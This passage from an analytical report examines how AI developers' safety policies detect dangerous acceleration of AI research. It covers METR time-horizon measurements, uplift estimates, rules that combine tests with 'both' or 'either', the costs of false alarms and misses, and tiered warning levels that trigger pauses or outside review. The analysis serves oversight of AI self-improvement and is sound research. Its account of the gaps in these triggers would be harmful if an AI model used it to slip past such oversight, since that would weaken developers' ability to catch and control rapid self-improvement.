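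The critic also objected that nobody could measure the fivefold speedup reliably, because OpenAI does not define what counts as equivalent progress. The critic added that OpenAI would be judging itself. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only main risk category without an outside evaluator.

As a remedy, the critic proposed that OpenAI halt development when METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, passes two months, with an independent body deciding whether it has. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for a leading AI conference without AI. The critic acknowledges that the exact length is arbitrary, but the proposal would commit OpenAI in advance to a number it does not control. Assuming the time horizon doubles about every three and a half months, the critic expected it to reach the limit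 in roughly two years.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol a month later show how hard the rule would be to apply. Sol's estimated horizon of 71 hours was well below the limit of two working months, or about 350 hours, but the confidence interval reached 11,400 hours. An independent body could not have said with confidence whether the model had crossed the limit. If the 71-hour estimate was right, the limit was about eight months away instead of two years.

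Better measurements would be expensive. TasteVal paid its experts $119 an hour. At that rate, one human attempt at a 350-hour task would cost about $42,000, and two attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost about $1.7 million. Models might also soon saturate these tasks.

Even a precise time horizon measures autonomy, but the danger the critic describes is faster progress. A model that can work alone for only a week might let a researcher direct many projects at once, so the company's research could speed up greatly before the horizon reached two months. Research could also speed up with no change in the horizon if staff learned to use the same model better. The rule might also take effect too early, because a model might pass the two-month limit on checkable tasks and still write papers that conference reviewers would reject.

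A time horizon has an advantage over uplift, because an outside group can measure it without seeing the company's internal records or estimating how its staff would work without AI. That makes it useful as one trigger among several, but a developer that used it as the only trigger could miss a dangerous speedup.

### Requiring both quantities, or either

A developer that measures both autonomy and uplift needs a rule for combining them. It can act only when both pass their thresholds, or as soon as either one does. OpenAI used the second kind of rule for Astra, under which a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. Anthropic's AI R&D threshold can also be met by either automation or acceleration.

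Suppose a developer has one test for autonomy and one for uplift. Each gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the model is below the threshold, and misses a model that is above it 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two rules lead to action this often:

| What is true of the model | Require both | Accept either |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 1% | 19% |
| Above the uplift threshold only | 8% | 82% |
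| Above both thresholds | 64% | 96% |

Requiring both high autonomy and high uplift nearly eliminates false alarms, but it would almost always miss a model like the hypothetical Y, which more than doubled researchers' output and could do little alone. That would be reasonable only if high uplift were harmless without high autonomy. This seems unlikely, because a team could work many times faster while people still choose the direction.

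Accepting either test as sufficient produces many more false alarms, and each extra test adds to them. With five independent tests, each with a 10% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the same overconfident staff judge both what a model can do alone and how much it helps them, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the second test will add less information than the table implies.

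By METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress had about doubled in October 2026, but people were still essential to the research. Under a rule that required both conditions, the threshold would clearly not have been crossed. Under a rule that accepted either, the answer would depend on whether such an uncertain estimate was good enough evidence that AI had doubled progress.

### What false alarms and misses cost

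How good the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs *F*, a miss costs *M*, and acting prevents the harm, the developer should act when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose missing a crossed threshold would do 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. The developer should then pause whenever the probability of a crossing is above 5%, even though most pauses at probabilities near 5% would be unnecessary. A judgment that the model has "probably not" crossed the threshold would be far from enough to justify continuing. Anthropic's statements that its confidence has fallen don't include a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether its estimate is above or below such a cutoff.

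A pause caused by a false alarm delays safety research that depends on the model and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. After several false alarms, managers may stop taking the threshold seriously or rewrite it. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its rivals to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model looks dangerous even though it hasn't technically crossed one. He thinks companies should need much stronger reasons than they do now to relax a rule, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

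This issue arises in the August report because version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect a week before the report's cut-off date. Under that version, AI does not cross the acceleration threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic believed that AI had been a key factor in *maintaining* its pace of progress, which is the kind of contribution the new wording excludes. The new wording probably did not decide the result, since Anthropic also thought its research was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. But the wording would matter if that estimate rose above 2x while the overall pace stayed the same.

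Missing a crossed threshold is serious in AI research because a company cannot take back what it has learned. Anthropic's main fear is a year in which AI-driven research produces the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to ten-billion-fold increase in scale, and it regards a doubled pace as an early warning. That warning may not come very early. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 9x in an ordinary year. A 1,000-fold increase is about 9^3.1, so the feared range would start at just over three times the ordinary pace. OpenAI's Critical level, at five times the 2024 pace, would fall within that range.

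Cheaper precautions justify earlier action. Suppose an outside review costs 0.02 units and would prevent a fifth of the harm from a miss. It is worth having at a probability above about 0.5%, a tenth of the level that justifies a pause. A developer could therefore set a series of warning levels, each with its own response:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff report high uplift, or a test of autonomy saturates | Measure the pace of progress directly and run a trial |
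| Progress is clearly faster and AI is a plausible cause | Bring in outside reviewers and strengthen security |
| The developer cannot rule out a doubling due to AI, or full automation | Pause the largest training runs until safeguards are ready |

With levels like these, a developer can act before it settles every disagreement between its measures. Mythos Preview would have reached the first level in April, when the task suite had saturated and staff reported 4x uplift. It probably would have reached the second as well, since the slope had risen by at least 1.86x, and the August report would have confirmed this. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic began that month, so the company did get the outside reviewers that the second level calls for, but its policy had no earlier threshold that would have required them.
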